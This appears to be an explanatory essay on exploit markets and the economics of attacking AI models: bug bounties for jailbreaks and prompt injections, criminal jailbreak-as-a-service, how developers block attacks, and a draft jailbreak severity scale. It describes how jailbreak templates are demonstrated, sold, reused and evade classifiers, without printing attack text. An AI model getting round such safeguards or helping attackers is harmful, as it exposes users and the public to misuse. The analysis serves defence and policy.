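Once a developer releases a fix, the price of an exploit drops, but rarely to zero. In *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market in the Cybercriminal Underground* (2021), Fuentes and Ding of the security company Trend Micro followed an exploit for Zyxel storage devices. In February 2020, a seller on a Russian-language forum wanted $20,000 for it. Zyxel released a fix about two weeks later, and another seller then advertised the exploit for $10,000. By August, a buyer was offering at most $2,000.

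The apparent 90% fall in six months comes from comparing two asking prices with a buyer's offer, and nobody knows what anyone paid. Advertisements for the same exploit show the trend better. The asking price of an exploit for the core of Windows dropped from $10,000 to $5,000 in about two months, and that of one for Magento, a program that runs online shops, from $10,000 to $7,000 in about three. Across the forums in 2019 and 2020, buyers typically offered $2,000 for an n-day exploit and more than $10,000 for a zero-day.

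How far the price falls depends on how many people install the fix. In Allodi's data, a Java exploit cost about 60% less if its flaw had been public for twice as long, while a Microsoft exploit cost only about 5% less. The Java estimate rests on just five exploits, but the steep drop is plausible because web browsers began blocking Java in 2013, which protected even people who had never installed a fix. Many owners of Microsoft software stayed vulnerable for years.

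In *Old Vulnerabilities, New AI Era, Amplified Risk*, Fuentes and Lee report that in February 2026, more than 270,000 computers were still exposed to a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed six years earlier. On underground forums from January 2023 to January 2026, they found that 70% of requested exploits targeted flaws more than two years old. Most buyers who named a price were willing to pay at least $5,000. The 2021 report had predicted that the n-day market would decline, but it has since recovered.

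Fuentes and Lee also compared underground prices with those of the Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that buys flaws and reports them to developers.

| Product | Underground price for an n-day exploit | Zero Day Initiative price for a zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| VMware ESXi (runs virtual servers) | over $1,000,000 | $100,000–150,000 |
| Microsoft Office | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Firefox | $5,000–100,000 | $50,000–100,000 |
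| Printers | $2,500 | $7,500–10,000 |

The table's prices for Office exploits are hard to believe, because they would mean that criminals pay as much for a flaw that Microsoft has already fixed as a legal buyer pays for one that nobody else knows about. The underground figures are asking prices, and the report contradicts itself by giving $115,000 as the highest price in its listings. It also reproduces an advertisement in which one seller asked $10,000 for an n-day Windows exploit and $150,000 for a zero-day. That fifteenfold difference is probably a better guide to how much a fix lowers an exploit's price, even though the two exploits used different flaws.

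The comparison suggests that bounties can compete with criminal markets for some products. Fuentes and Ding found forum members discussing legal bounties favourably and sharing tips for claiming them. Others complained about slow replies and trouble getting paid, and a small group sold their exploits to criminals instead. Prompt payment might sway these people more than a larger bounty would.

### When AI finds the flaws

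Most of this evidence comes from a time when finding a serious flaw took a skilled person a lot of work. That work became much cheaper in 2026. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test in which seven publicly available AI models looked for a critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. The flaw was not in the models' training data. Eight months earlier, the best model had spent 25 hours and $350 without finding it. In July a model found it for $43, and by September finding it took 13 minutes and about $4.

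Xint sells automated security testing and chose the flaw, so the result may not be typical. An attacker would also have to pay for searches that find nothing. But even if only one search in a thousand succeeded, finding a flaw this serious would cost about $4,000 at the September price.

Turning flaws into a working exploit has become faster too. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain Exploit* (2026) reports that XBOW, a security company, took six days to combine three flaws, which Google has since fixed, into an attack that could run an intruder's code on a Windows computer. BUSBY's experts needed a median of 22 days to write an exploit after finding a usable flaw.

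Nobody knows yet what this will do to prices. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026), a post from the security firm Margin Research, calls the future of the exploit market one of the most hotly debated topics in the business. A larger supply of exploits should make them cheaper, but developers can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and the flaws that remain may then be harder to find and worth more. Herr and colleagues suggested in 2017 that more frequent rediscovery could shorten an exploit's useful life and still raise its price, because exploits that nobody else had found would be scarcer. Fuentes and Lee saw no collapse in prices, but their data end in January 2026, before the fall in costs that Xint measured.

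The effect on rediscovery is easier to predict. Suppose 13 teams search the same program and each has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw within a year. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12%, which is close to Herr and colleagues' overall rate. With 100 teams, it is 63%. When searching costs less, more teams search, and each team's chance probably rises too.

That calculation assumes that the teams work independently, which they don't if they all use the same few models. Many teams will then find the same easy flaws at once, and they may all miss the same harder ones. If someone finds a flaw with a public model, anyone else with $4 can probably find it too, so the rates from 2017 are likely to be too low for such flaws. The rates may still hold for flaws that today's public models can't find, although Xint's flaw was one of these only a few months before a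 model found it for $43.

AI also shortens the time people have to install a fix. Attackers can learn about a flaw by comparing the versions of a program from before and after the fix. On RuMarket, half of the exploits sold on their own appeared within 75 days of the flaw becoming public. Fuentes and Ding cite an estimate that organisations took about 50 days to fix a critical flaw in one of their applications. An organisation that took 50 days would often have fixed the flaw before the exploit went on sale. If attackers now need only six days, as XBOW did for its Chrome exploit, the same organisation is exposed for more than six weeks.

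The six-day figure comes from one project by specialists and doesn't measure how quickly criminals typically respond to a fix. But there is broader evidence that they are speeding up. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined disclosure and exploitation statistics and found that AI is measurably changing how fast flaws are discovered and exploited. The trend began before AI could do this work, since the delay before new exploits reached RuMarket was already shrinking by roughly 30% a year.

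## Whether attacks on AI can be bought and sold

Like a software exploit, an attack on AI is worth trading only if it meets four conditions:

- The seller can prove that it works before the buyer pays.
- Buyers can't easily copy it and pass it on.
- It keeps working long enough to earn back its price.
- Somebody gains from using it and has no free substitute that is nearly as good.

A jailbreak is easier to demonstrate than a software exploit, but it is also easier to copy, and the developer can disable it faster.

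### Proving that it works

A seller can demonstrate a jailbreak without revealing it. The buyer chooses a request that the model normally refuses, and the seller inserts it into the jailbreak template, runs the resulting prompt, and sends back only the model's answer. Miller had no equally safe way to demonstrate a software exploit.

A seller can show a buyer an answer that the attack produced, but the buyer can't tell which model wrote it. A dishonest seller could use an open model with no safeguards and claim that the answer came from a well-defended one. An honest demonstration is also risky, because the text passes through the developer's servers, where a safety classifier may flag it.

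Indirect prompt injections are harder to demonstrate safely because the most convincing test, attacking the buyer's own agent, also gives the buyer the text of the injection.

A single success also proves little. If an attack works 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, it has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 tries. The seller can then show the buyer the success and leave out the failures. Ten fresh attempts would be much better evidence, since an attack this weak would succeed in five or more of them only about once in every 16,000 sets of ten.

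Mozilla's 0DIN programme, a lawful buyer of attacks on other companies' models, deals with part of this problem in its terms, which were updated in October 2026. A finder first sends a general summary and the names of the affected models. Within three working days, 0DIN replies with a likely price range, and the finder decides whether to send the details. The finder still has to reveal the attack before there is a contract, so the arrangement depends on 0DIN's reputation.

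### Keeping buyers from copying it

Since a template is only text, a buyer can resell it right away at a lower price. Buyers who plan to use it have some reason to keep it secret, because wider use tends to bring a faster fix, but that reason disappears once they have finished with it. The seller therefore has to earn most of the money from the first few buyers, who may prefer to wait for the price to drop.

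A developer that buys an attack doesn't have this problem, because it wants to block the attack, which makes any copies worthless. But it does need to avoid paying repeatedly for the same discovery. In its public bounty for software flaws, Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and gives a single reward for several flaws with the same cause. 0DIN also pays later finders. For minor flaws, the second finder gets half the usual reward and the third gets a fifth. For more serious ones, everyone who reports the flaw within a week of the first report shares the reward.

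It makes sense for a developer to pay one bounty per underlying flaw, because it may need only one fix. But a criminal with a template that works on 20 tasks or 10,000 victims can profit from every one of them. The bounty for that template may be no larger than the bounty for a much narrower attack.

### Lasting long enough to repay the price

For a buyer of a template, the price replaces the cost of discovery in the break-even formula. The attacker in the earlier example made an average of $1.50 per target and reached 1,000 targets a day. A buyer with the same returns who expects a fix after five days can pay at most $7,500 without losing money. If the fix takes thirty days, the limit is $45,000.

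The buyer doesn't know how long the attack will work, because the developer can change its model or classifier without notice. If the attack fails the day after the sale, the buyer can't easily tell whether the seller cheated or the developer happened to block it. A cautious buyer would offer much less than $45,000, or insist on paying by the week.

0DIN tries its catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model, which gives some evidence about how long jailbreaks last. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8, and 11 on Claude Fable 5. The 11 is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before the test had finished. 0DIN sells a scanner for this kind of testing, so it benefits when old attacks seem to matter.

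Judging by these figures, an attacker targeting the newest Claude model would often have needed to buy a new jailbreak after each release. A jailbreak for an older model could keep its value longer if the developer left the model available and didn't update the model's safeguards.

### Finding someone who gains from it

Anyone selling a jailbreak competes with free jailbreaks and with open models that have few safeguards. A jailbreak is therefore worth only as much as the extra help the restricted model can provide. A fraudster has no reason to pay for one if a free model writes equally good phishing emails.

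Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the model's score on difficult science questions dropped from 74% to as low as 32% under some jailbreaks, though others reduced it less. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Someone who bought one of the most damaging jailbreaks would get past the safeguards but reach a model that had lost most of its expertise.

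Someone who buys an indirect prompt injection hopes to profit from its victims, so the attack's value depends on how many people use vulnerable agents and what those agents can access. OpenAI hadn't seen significant criminal use of such attacks by November 2025, which suggests demand was still low. Demand could grow as people give agents access to more of their accounts.

Developers have a clearer reason to pay, since a jailbreak they buy can help them protect every user of the model.

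### What the lawful buyers pay for

Bounties for jailbreaks are recent. When OpenAI started its first bug bounty in 2023, it asked people to report problems with the model's safety through a separate form, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company yet had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. That month, Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk area such as chemical or biological weapons. It raised the maximum to $25,000 in May 2025, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). In a July 2025 comparison of seven developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with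 risks from powerful technology, only Anthropic had a bounty for universal jailbreaks.

OpenAI joined it that same month with *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which invited researchers to look for a universal jailbreak of its ChatGPT agent. The next round, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got the model to answer all ten test questions about biological and chemical dangers. The first team to get the same answers with several prompts would receive $10,000, so OpenAI offered two and a half times as much for a single reusable prompt.

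In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) again offered $25,000, this time for five questions. It covered only GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, the company's coding tool. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the bounty a permanent private programme that would cover GPT-5.6 and later models.

OpenAI launched a separate, public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026. It covers problems such as indirect prompt injections that make a user's agent leak private data or do something harmful (OpenAI, 2026). The attack must work at least half the time, and jailbreaks don't qualify. The top reward is $7,500, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

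Google makes a similar distinction. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme, announced in October 2025, excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections, though the second exclusion covers only direct injections. Google pays if a planted text makes one of its products take a harmful action or reveal a user's data. Bonuses can raise the maximum reward from $20,000 to the $30,000 mentioned in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. By the time of the announcement, Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products under earlier rules.

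The developers exclude jailbreaks mainly because jailbreaks are hard to fix. OpenAI's rules call disallowed content "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which predate the October programme, explain that a product's useful features can make abuse possible, so the company may have to limit the abuse without removing the feature.

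0DIN buys ordinary jailbreaks but pays little for them. In mid-2026, its *Program Scope* listed $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards and $15,000 for extracting the model. The October terms allow up to $5,000 for the most serious jailbreaks. The attack must be new and must work on the latest generation of a widely used model.

| Programme | What it buys | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
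| OpenAI biology bounty (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | $50,000 |
| Anthropic private bounty (2026) | New universal jailbreaks for biological threats | $35,000 |
| Google AI programme (October 2025) | Indirect injections and other attacks on users or on Google; no jailbreaks | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| 0DIN (October 2026) | Jailbreaks, injections and other attacks on many companies' models | $15,000, or $5,000 for a jailbreak |
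| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Indirect injections and other harm involving agents; no jailbreaks | $7,500 |

OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty pays much more, up to $172,000, for flaws in the company's software. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the base reward for an exceptional flaw is up to $100,000, and bonuses account for the rest.

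### Competition prizes

Developers and their partners also buy attacks in bulk through competitions. Gray Swan's 2025 contest had a prize pool of $171,800, and the later one had $40,000. Each pool came to about $86 per participant. The 2025 organisers got more than 60,000 successful attacks for less than $3 each, and the later contest produced 8,648 for about $4.60 each.

Those averages make attacks look very cheap, partly because they count every success, including easy ones against weak models and near-copies of other attacks. They also don't show what a winner earned, since participants competed for the money. A buyer who wanted only the few templates that worked broadly would have had to pay for the whole contest.

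Gray Swan's next contest offered far more, with a $300,000 pool for indirect prompt injections (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents now takes much more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. Scarcer skills would push up the price of an attack, but the larger pool may just reflect a bigger contest and richer sponsors.

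### What a bounty measures

A bounty shows what a developer is willing to pay for an attack under its own rules, not how much harm the attack could do. OpenAI's $50,000 reward, for example, does not measure the harm a biological attack would cause.

It also doesn't show what discovery costs. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break a version of Claude guarded by new safety classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one. Anthropic had promised $30,000 in prizes and paid $55,000, or about $15 an hour. At the $200 an hour assumed earlier for an expert, the same hours would have cost $740,000.

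Anthropic got even more work for its money in an earlier private test, where 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to win up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and none found one. Many people evidently do this work for reasons other than money, so the rewards would understate the cost of hiring them.

A reward can also be much higher than the cost of finding the attack. The UK AI Security Institute's testers spent about $1,200 worth of time, at the same assumed rate, developing a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. If a biological jailbreak of that model had taken them equally long, OpenAI's $25,000 reward would have been about 20 times the value of their time.

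Doubling a bounty can attract people who otherwise wouldn't search for an exploit. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol by random search would cost more than $14,000 on average, if such a jailbreak exists. Someone who spends $14,000 needs at least a 56% chance of winning a $25,000 bounty to break even, but only a 28% chance if the bounty is $50,000. They would also need OpenAI to accept their application.

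An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence that a model is safe, because few people may have tried to claim it, or someone may have found a jailbreak and preferred to keep it or publish it. The amount of effort people spent trying to break the model is much more informative. For example, Anthropic reports that people testing its newer classifiers made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

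### Complaints about the bounties

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these programmes are too narrow and pay too little. According to the post, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded only six reports, and its average payment over the previous three months was $250, the lowest amount the programme pays.

Those figures don't describe OpenAI's bounties as a whole. The Security Bug Bounty had paid rewards for 409 flaws since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and DIGIT put its recent average payout at about $591.

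The post also says that the Safety Bug Bounty started in July 2025, but OpenAI announced it in March 2026. Six awards in about two months would be less damning than six in almost a year. However, DIGIT reported that the programme had made two awards averaging $500 within days of its launch. If all six awards came after the launch and none was below $250, the six should have averaged at least $333. Perhaps the programme was running privately before OpenAI announced it, or one of the published figures is wrong. In any case, the awards totalled at most a few thousand dollars.

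According to the post, OpenAI most likely made few awards because its products were already fairly robust, but it's also possible that too few people knew about the programme or that OpenAI rejected too many reports. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it has rejected or why.

The post's objection to the 50% rule is stronger. A template that works 5% of the time misses OpenAI's threshold, yet an attacker who sends it to 10,000 people can expect 500 victims. A developer needs to reproduce an attack to confirm the report and test a fix, but an automated test can easily make 59 independent attempts, enough for a 95% chance of seeing an attack that works 5% of the time succeed at least once. OpenAI's detailed rules are somewhat more flexible than its announcement, since they allow less reliable attacks if the impact is high and the finder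 can show that the result wasn't a fluke.

The post also objects to the secrecy of the private programmes. OpenAI's biology bounty requires a non-disclosure agreement covering every prompt, answer, finding and message. The agreement keeps dangerous material out of circulation, but winners who can't discuss their work give up the public credit that motivates many people who share jailbreaks. The cash may not make up for that for someone like Pliny, who turned down an Anthropic contest over secrecy.

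The post had drawn no comments by early June 2026. In July, OpenAI addressed two of the post's complaints by doubling the biology reward and ending the three-month limit, but applicants must still be selected and sign the agreement. Anthropic has since opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, which it announced with its draft severity scale.

### Why criminals sell access instead

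A criminal with a working jailbreak can sell the use of it without handing over the text. Customers send their requests to the seller's service, which applies the jailbreak and returns the model's answers. Customers never see the jailbreak, so they can't copy it. They can try the service briefly before spending much money, and if the developer blocks the jailbreak, the seller can replace it. Criminals who rented out exploit kits solved the same problems in much the same way.

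Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024) studied the early form of this business in *Malla*. They examined 212 malicious services and chatbots built on language models and identified eight underlying models and 182 prompts for getting past safeguards. Some of the services ran openly available models without safeguards, while others used jailbreaks on commercial models. Most of the 212 were chatbots on ordinary hosting sites, so the total greatly overstates the number of underground businesses. The eight models are also long out of date.

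In more recent cases, sellers have also offered access to AI services. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft described a group that used stolen customer credentials to get into AI services, altered what the services would do, and resold access. Buyers also got instructions for producing harmful material, including sexual images of celebrities. They were paying partly for the use of someone else's account, which a jailbreak alone wouldn't have given them.

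Buyers of access can't easily check what they are getting either. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in its *AI Threat Tracker* that an underground toolkit advertised as a custom-built AI for cyberattacks ran on commercial products, including Google's Gemini, so customers may have paid extra for a custom model that didn't exist.

There is much less evidence that criminals regularly sell the attack texts themselves. Stevens found marketplace-like conversations, but without confirmed prices. There is even less public evidence of a trade in templates for indirect injection. Private sales would be hard to observe, so some trade in both may exist.

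A developer's options are affected by whether criminals sell attack texts or access to a model. If a service depends on one jailbreak of a commercial model, the developer can cut off all the service's customers by blocking that jailbreak, until the seller finds another. Closing the accounts the service uses can have the same effect. Neither measure works against a seller who runs an open model on their own computers.

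## How developers rate and fix a reported attack

When a developer blocks an attack template, it stops working for everyone who copied, bought or rented it. But nearly every fix also makes the product slightly worse for legitimate users, so developers must judge which attacks are serious enough to justify a fix. In June 2026, a disagreement over one such judgment took Anthropic's strongest public model offline for almost three weeks.

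### How a fix differs from a software patch

A programmer who fixes an ordinary software flaw can usually identify the mistake. If a program never checked the length of a password, for example, the programmer adds the check and can explain exactly why the attack no longer works. A language model has no faulty line of code to correct, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and nobody knows which ones to change to stop a particular attack without affecting anything else. The developer instead trains the model on examples or adds a safeguard around it, then measures how often the attack still succeeds. The success rate might be 1%, but it is rarely zero.

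Ordinary software patches also rarely inconvenience honest users, because they had no use for the flaw. But attackers often want something from an AI model that other people want for good reasons. A company's security staff may ask a model to look for weaknesses in the company's own software, and a thief may ask it to do the same with stolen code, so a safeguard that stops the thief will sometimes stop the staff too.

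AI developers can update a hosted model for every user at once, and they reveal less than ordinary software developers do when they fix a flaw. Attackers can compare ordinary software before and after a fix, but with a hosted model they can only send requests and see which ones fail. A seller of n-day exploits would therefore have little to offer, except against companies that run their own copies of a model.

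Customers can't inspect the fix either, and even the UK AI Security Institute was unable to verify OpenAI's final update to GPT-5.5's safeguards.

### Four kinds of fix

A developer can change the model or the system around it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers both kinds of safeguard and describes the known limits of each. Developers rarely publish how long a fix took, so the times in this table are rough estimates.

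| Fix | How soon it takes effect | What it stops | What it costs ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | Usually weeks or months | Many similar attacks, but unreliably | The model may refuse more requests or change in other ways |
| Updating a classifier | Days or weeks | One template, or a class if the training examples vary enough | Some harmless requests fail |
| Restricting the agent | As soon as the company changes a setting | Every attack that needs the removed ability | The agent does less or asks for approval more often |
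| Banning abusers | After the misuse has begun | A person or group, but not the template | The developer keeps more data and sometimes bans the wrong person |

To retrain a model, the developer shows it examples of attacks along with the responses it should have given. The model can then resist many attacks that weren't in the examples. Many attacks that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, failed on its successor. But retraining can also change how the model behaves in unrelated conversations, so the developer has to test it again before releasing it. That helps explain why one jailbreak still worked on GPT-4 after more than 240 days online.

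Developers can't count on a more capable model to resist attacks better. Davies reports that capability test scores account for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He attributes the safety improvements to engineering aimed at safety.

A safety classifier is much smaller than the model it guards, so the developer can retrain it sooner, without changing the model. The main drawback is false alarms. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from early 2025, raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 extra refusals in every million requests. If 100 of the million were attacks and the classifier caught them all, 97% of the requests it blocked would be harmless.

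Developers can choose how many false alarms to accept. A classifier scores each request, and the developer decides how high the score must be before it is blocked. Anthropic sets this threshold low enough to block many requests that are probably fine, and calls the extra blocked area a "safety margin". A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier will then often reach only something harmless. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin larger than in any earlier launch, knowing this would annoy people.

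Of the four fixes, only restricting what an agent can do, for example by not letting it send email, reliably stops new attacks, because it works without anyone recognising the attack. But it does little against a jailbreak whose goal is the answer itself, such as instructions for making a weapon. The nearest equivalent for such jailbreaks is to restrict who may use the model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, only to a small number of organisations it trusted to use it for defence.

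To detect and ban abusers, a developer has to keep records of what people ask. Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks and shut down successful attacks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company admits that this has a real downside with customers, some of whom presumably don't want their data stored at all. Bans are also nearly useless against indirect prompt injection, because the account used in the attack belongs to the victim and the attacker may not have one.

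Against jailbreaks, bans work best alongside another fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jailbreak gets past a classifier 1% of the time, and that each blocked attempt carries a 5% chance that the developer closes the account. The attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account is:

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 17%

An attacker facing both the classifier and the bans needs about six accounts on average to succeed, which is a nuisance for a professional and may make an amateur give up. Without the bans, a patient attacker would eventually succeed. If the bans stayed but a weak classifier let half the attempts through, the attacker would succeed 95% of the time. Anthropic calls combining defenses in this way "defense in depth".

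Fixes of these kinds now seem to work well against reusable templates on the best-defended models. In roughly 50,000 attempts against each of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, jailbreaks that disguised a request with a fixed template succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Nearly all the successful attacks came from a program that rewrote its text whenever the model refused, and the successful ones usually needed only one or two revisions. Developers have therefore made much more progress against templates than against programs that generate new attacks.

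### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. Testers inside and outside the company, including teams from the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

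Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, their report showed the model identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated an exploit. The US government learned of the report.

At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order barring all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos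 5* advised AI companies to consider whether they too needed a way to check nationality.

Anthropic wrote that evening that the letter cited national security but gave no specifics. The company understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, but officials had so far offered only verbal evidence of it.

A jailbreak of Fable 5 might understandably alarm a government. Fable 5 runs on the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only Fable 5's safeguards keep those abilities from the public. A report of a way past them could mean that anyone would soon have something close to Mythos 5, and on 12 June the government may not have known how much the technique would let people do.

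Anthropic complied but objected. It had reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique was narrow, that the flaws the technique exposed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It suspected that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, no leading developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

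Anthropic's later tests supported its main point. It reported on 30 June that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

Still, the safeguards may have failed to block something they were supposed to block. Anthropic describes the behaviour as a borderline case involving routine defensive work. But the list of uses it published after the relaunch puts exploit development in a category that Fable 5 should block, and the company says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Code that demonstrates an exploit seems to belong in that category, even if a weaker model could have written it.

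During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. Researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, which had sent the order, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July.

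The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 already had this problem before the suspension. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate it because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Users who pay for the stronger model lose out when the weaker one responds, even though they still get an answer.

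The new classifier may not have hindered attackers much. When it blocks a request, the system sends the request to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anyone who wanted that help could also have asked GPT-5.5. If Anthropic's tests are right, the fix probably did more to settle the dispute with the government than to prevent attacks, and it mistakenly blocks some of programmers' harmless requests.

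False alarms are harder to avoid when the model's help would be more dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that researchers sometimes have to make the compounds that cause a disease to study a treatment. In its assessments, the company found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't get elsewhere, so a loose classifier would be much riskier here than for the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic plans to improve the classifiers and give approved researchers wider access.

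### A scale for severity

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic and the government could look at the same demonstration and disagree about whether it was a minor finding or an emergency. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a scale, which it calls Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. It has five levels:

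- CJS-0: none, or informational
- CJS-1: low
- CJS-2: medium
- CJS-3: high
- CJS-4: critical

Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. To find the level, an assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores.

Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for results that match an expert's work, or greatly speed up an expert, and would have severe consequences if misused. A jailbreak that produces both good and useless results scores lower, because the attacker still needs expertise to tell them apart. If the capability gain is zero, the assessment ends and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

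Breadth is the number of different tasks, targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.

Ease of weaponization measures how little work it takes to use a jailbreak once someone knows the technique. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that takes a skilled user many attempts scores low. Skill here means skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in cyberattacks. A jailbreak could therefore be very easy to use and still give an expert in cyberattacks nothing new.

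Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A technique gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It scores zero if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted finder is keeping it confidential.

The sum gives a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak had revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer had no quick fix, or if the jailbreak became more dangerous when combined with another.

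The level can also change while the jailbreak stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell before any other tool did would have scored high. Finding it today would score zero, because every security scanner already detects it.

### How the scale measures reuse and sharing

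The four criteria correspond fairly closely to the quantities in the break-even formula from the earlier section on costs.

| Criterion | Closest quantity in the formula |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | v, what one success is worth |
| Breadth | N, the number of targets |
| Ease of weaponization | a, the cost of each use, and p, the chance that it works |
| Discoverability | F, the cost of discovery, for the next attacker |

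Breadth measures how many tasks an attacker can reuse a jailbreak for, and so how widely they can spread the effort of finding it. The scale therefore rates a reusable template higher than a less reusable jailbreak that is equally powerful on a single task.

Discoverability measures how widely a template has been shared. If a finder keeps a template confidential and later posts it on a public forum, its score rises from zero to the maximum, even though the text is unchanged.

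An attack can also be easy to discover before anyone has published the finished version. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a person could find the public components of some of FAR.AI's jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes with an ordinary web search, though they would still have to combine them.

If each extra point stands for several times more danger, adding the scores multiplies the dangers, just as adding exponents multiplies numbers. This is consistent with the formula, which multiplies N by the expected value of each success. For example, if a point meant a threefold increase, a jailbreak that scored one point higher on both breadth and discoverability would be nine times as dangerous. Anthropic describes the scale as only "logarithmic in spirit", so the levels are not that precise.

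A discoverability score of zero can be misleading because other people can find the same jailbreak even if the first finder stays silent. For some kinds of software, more than a fifth of serious flaws were reported by a second finder. A jailbreak also gets a lower severity rating if its finder reports it privately instead of publishing it, so publishing may get a faster fix. If developers used the scale to decide what to fix first without correcting for this, they would reward people for going public.

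A jailbreak scores low on capability gain if the attacker could get the same help from another widely available model, including one with weak safeguards. This makes sense for deciding whether a particular fix will prevent any attacks. But it means one poorly defended model would lower the severity scores of other developers' jailbreaks. If every developer reasons this way, each can cite the others as a reason not to fix its own.

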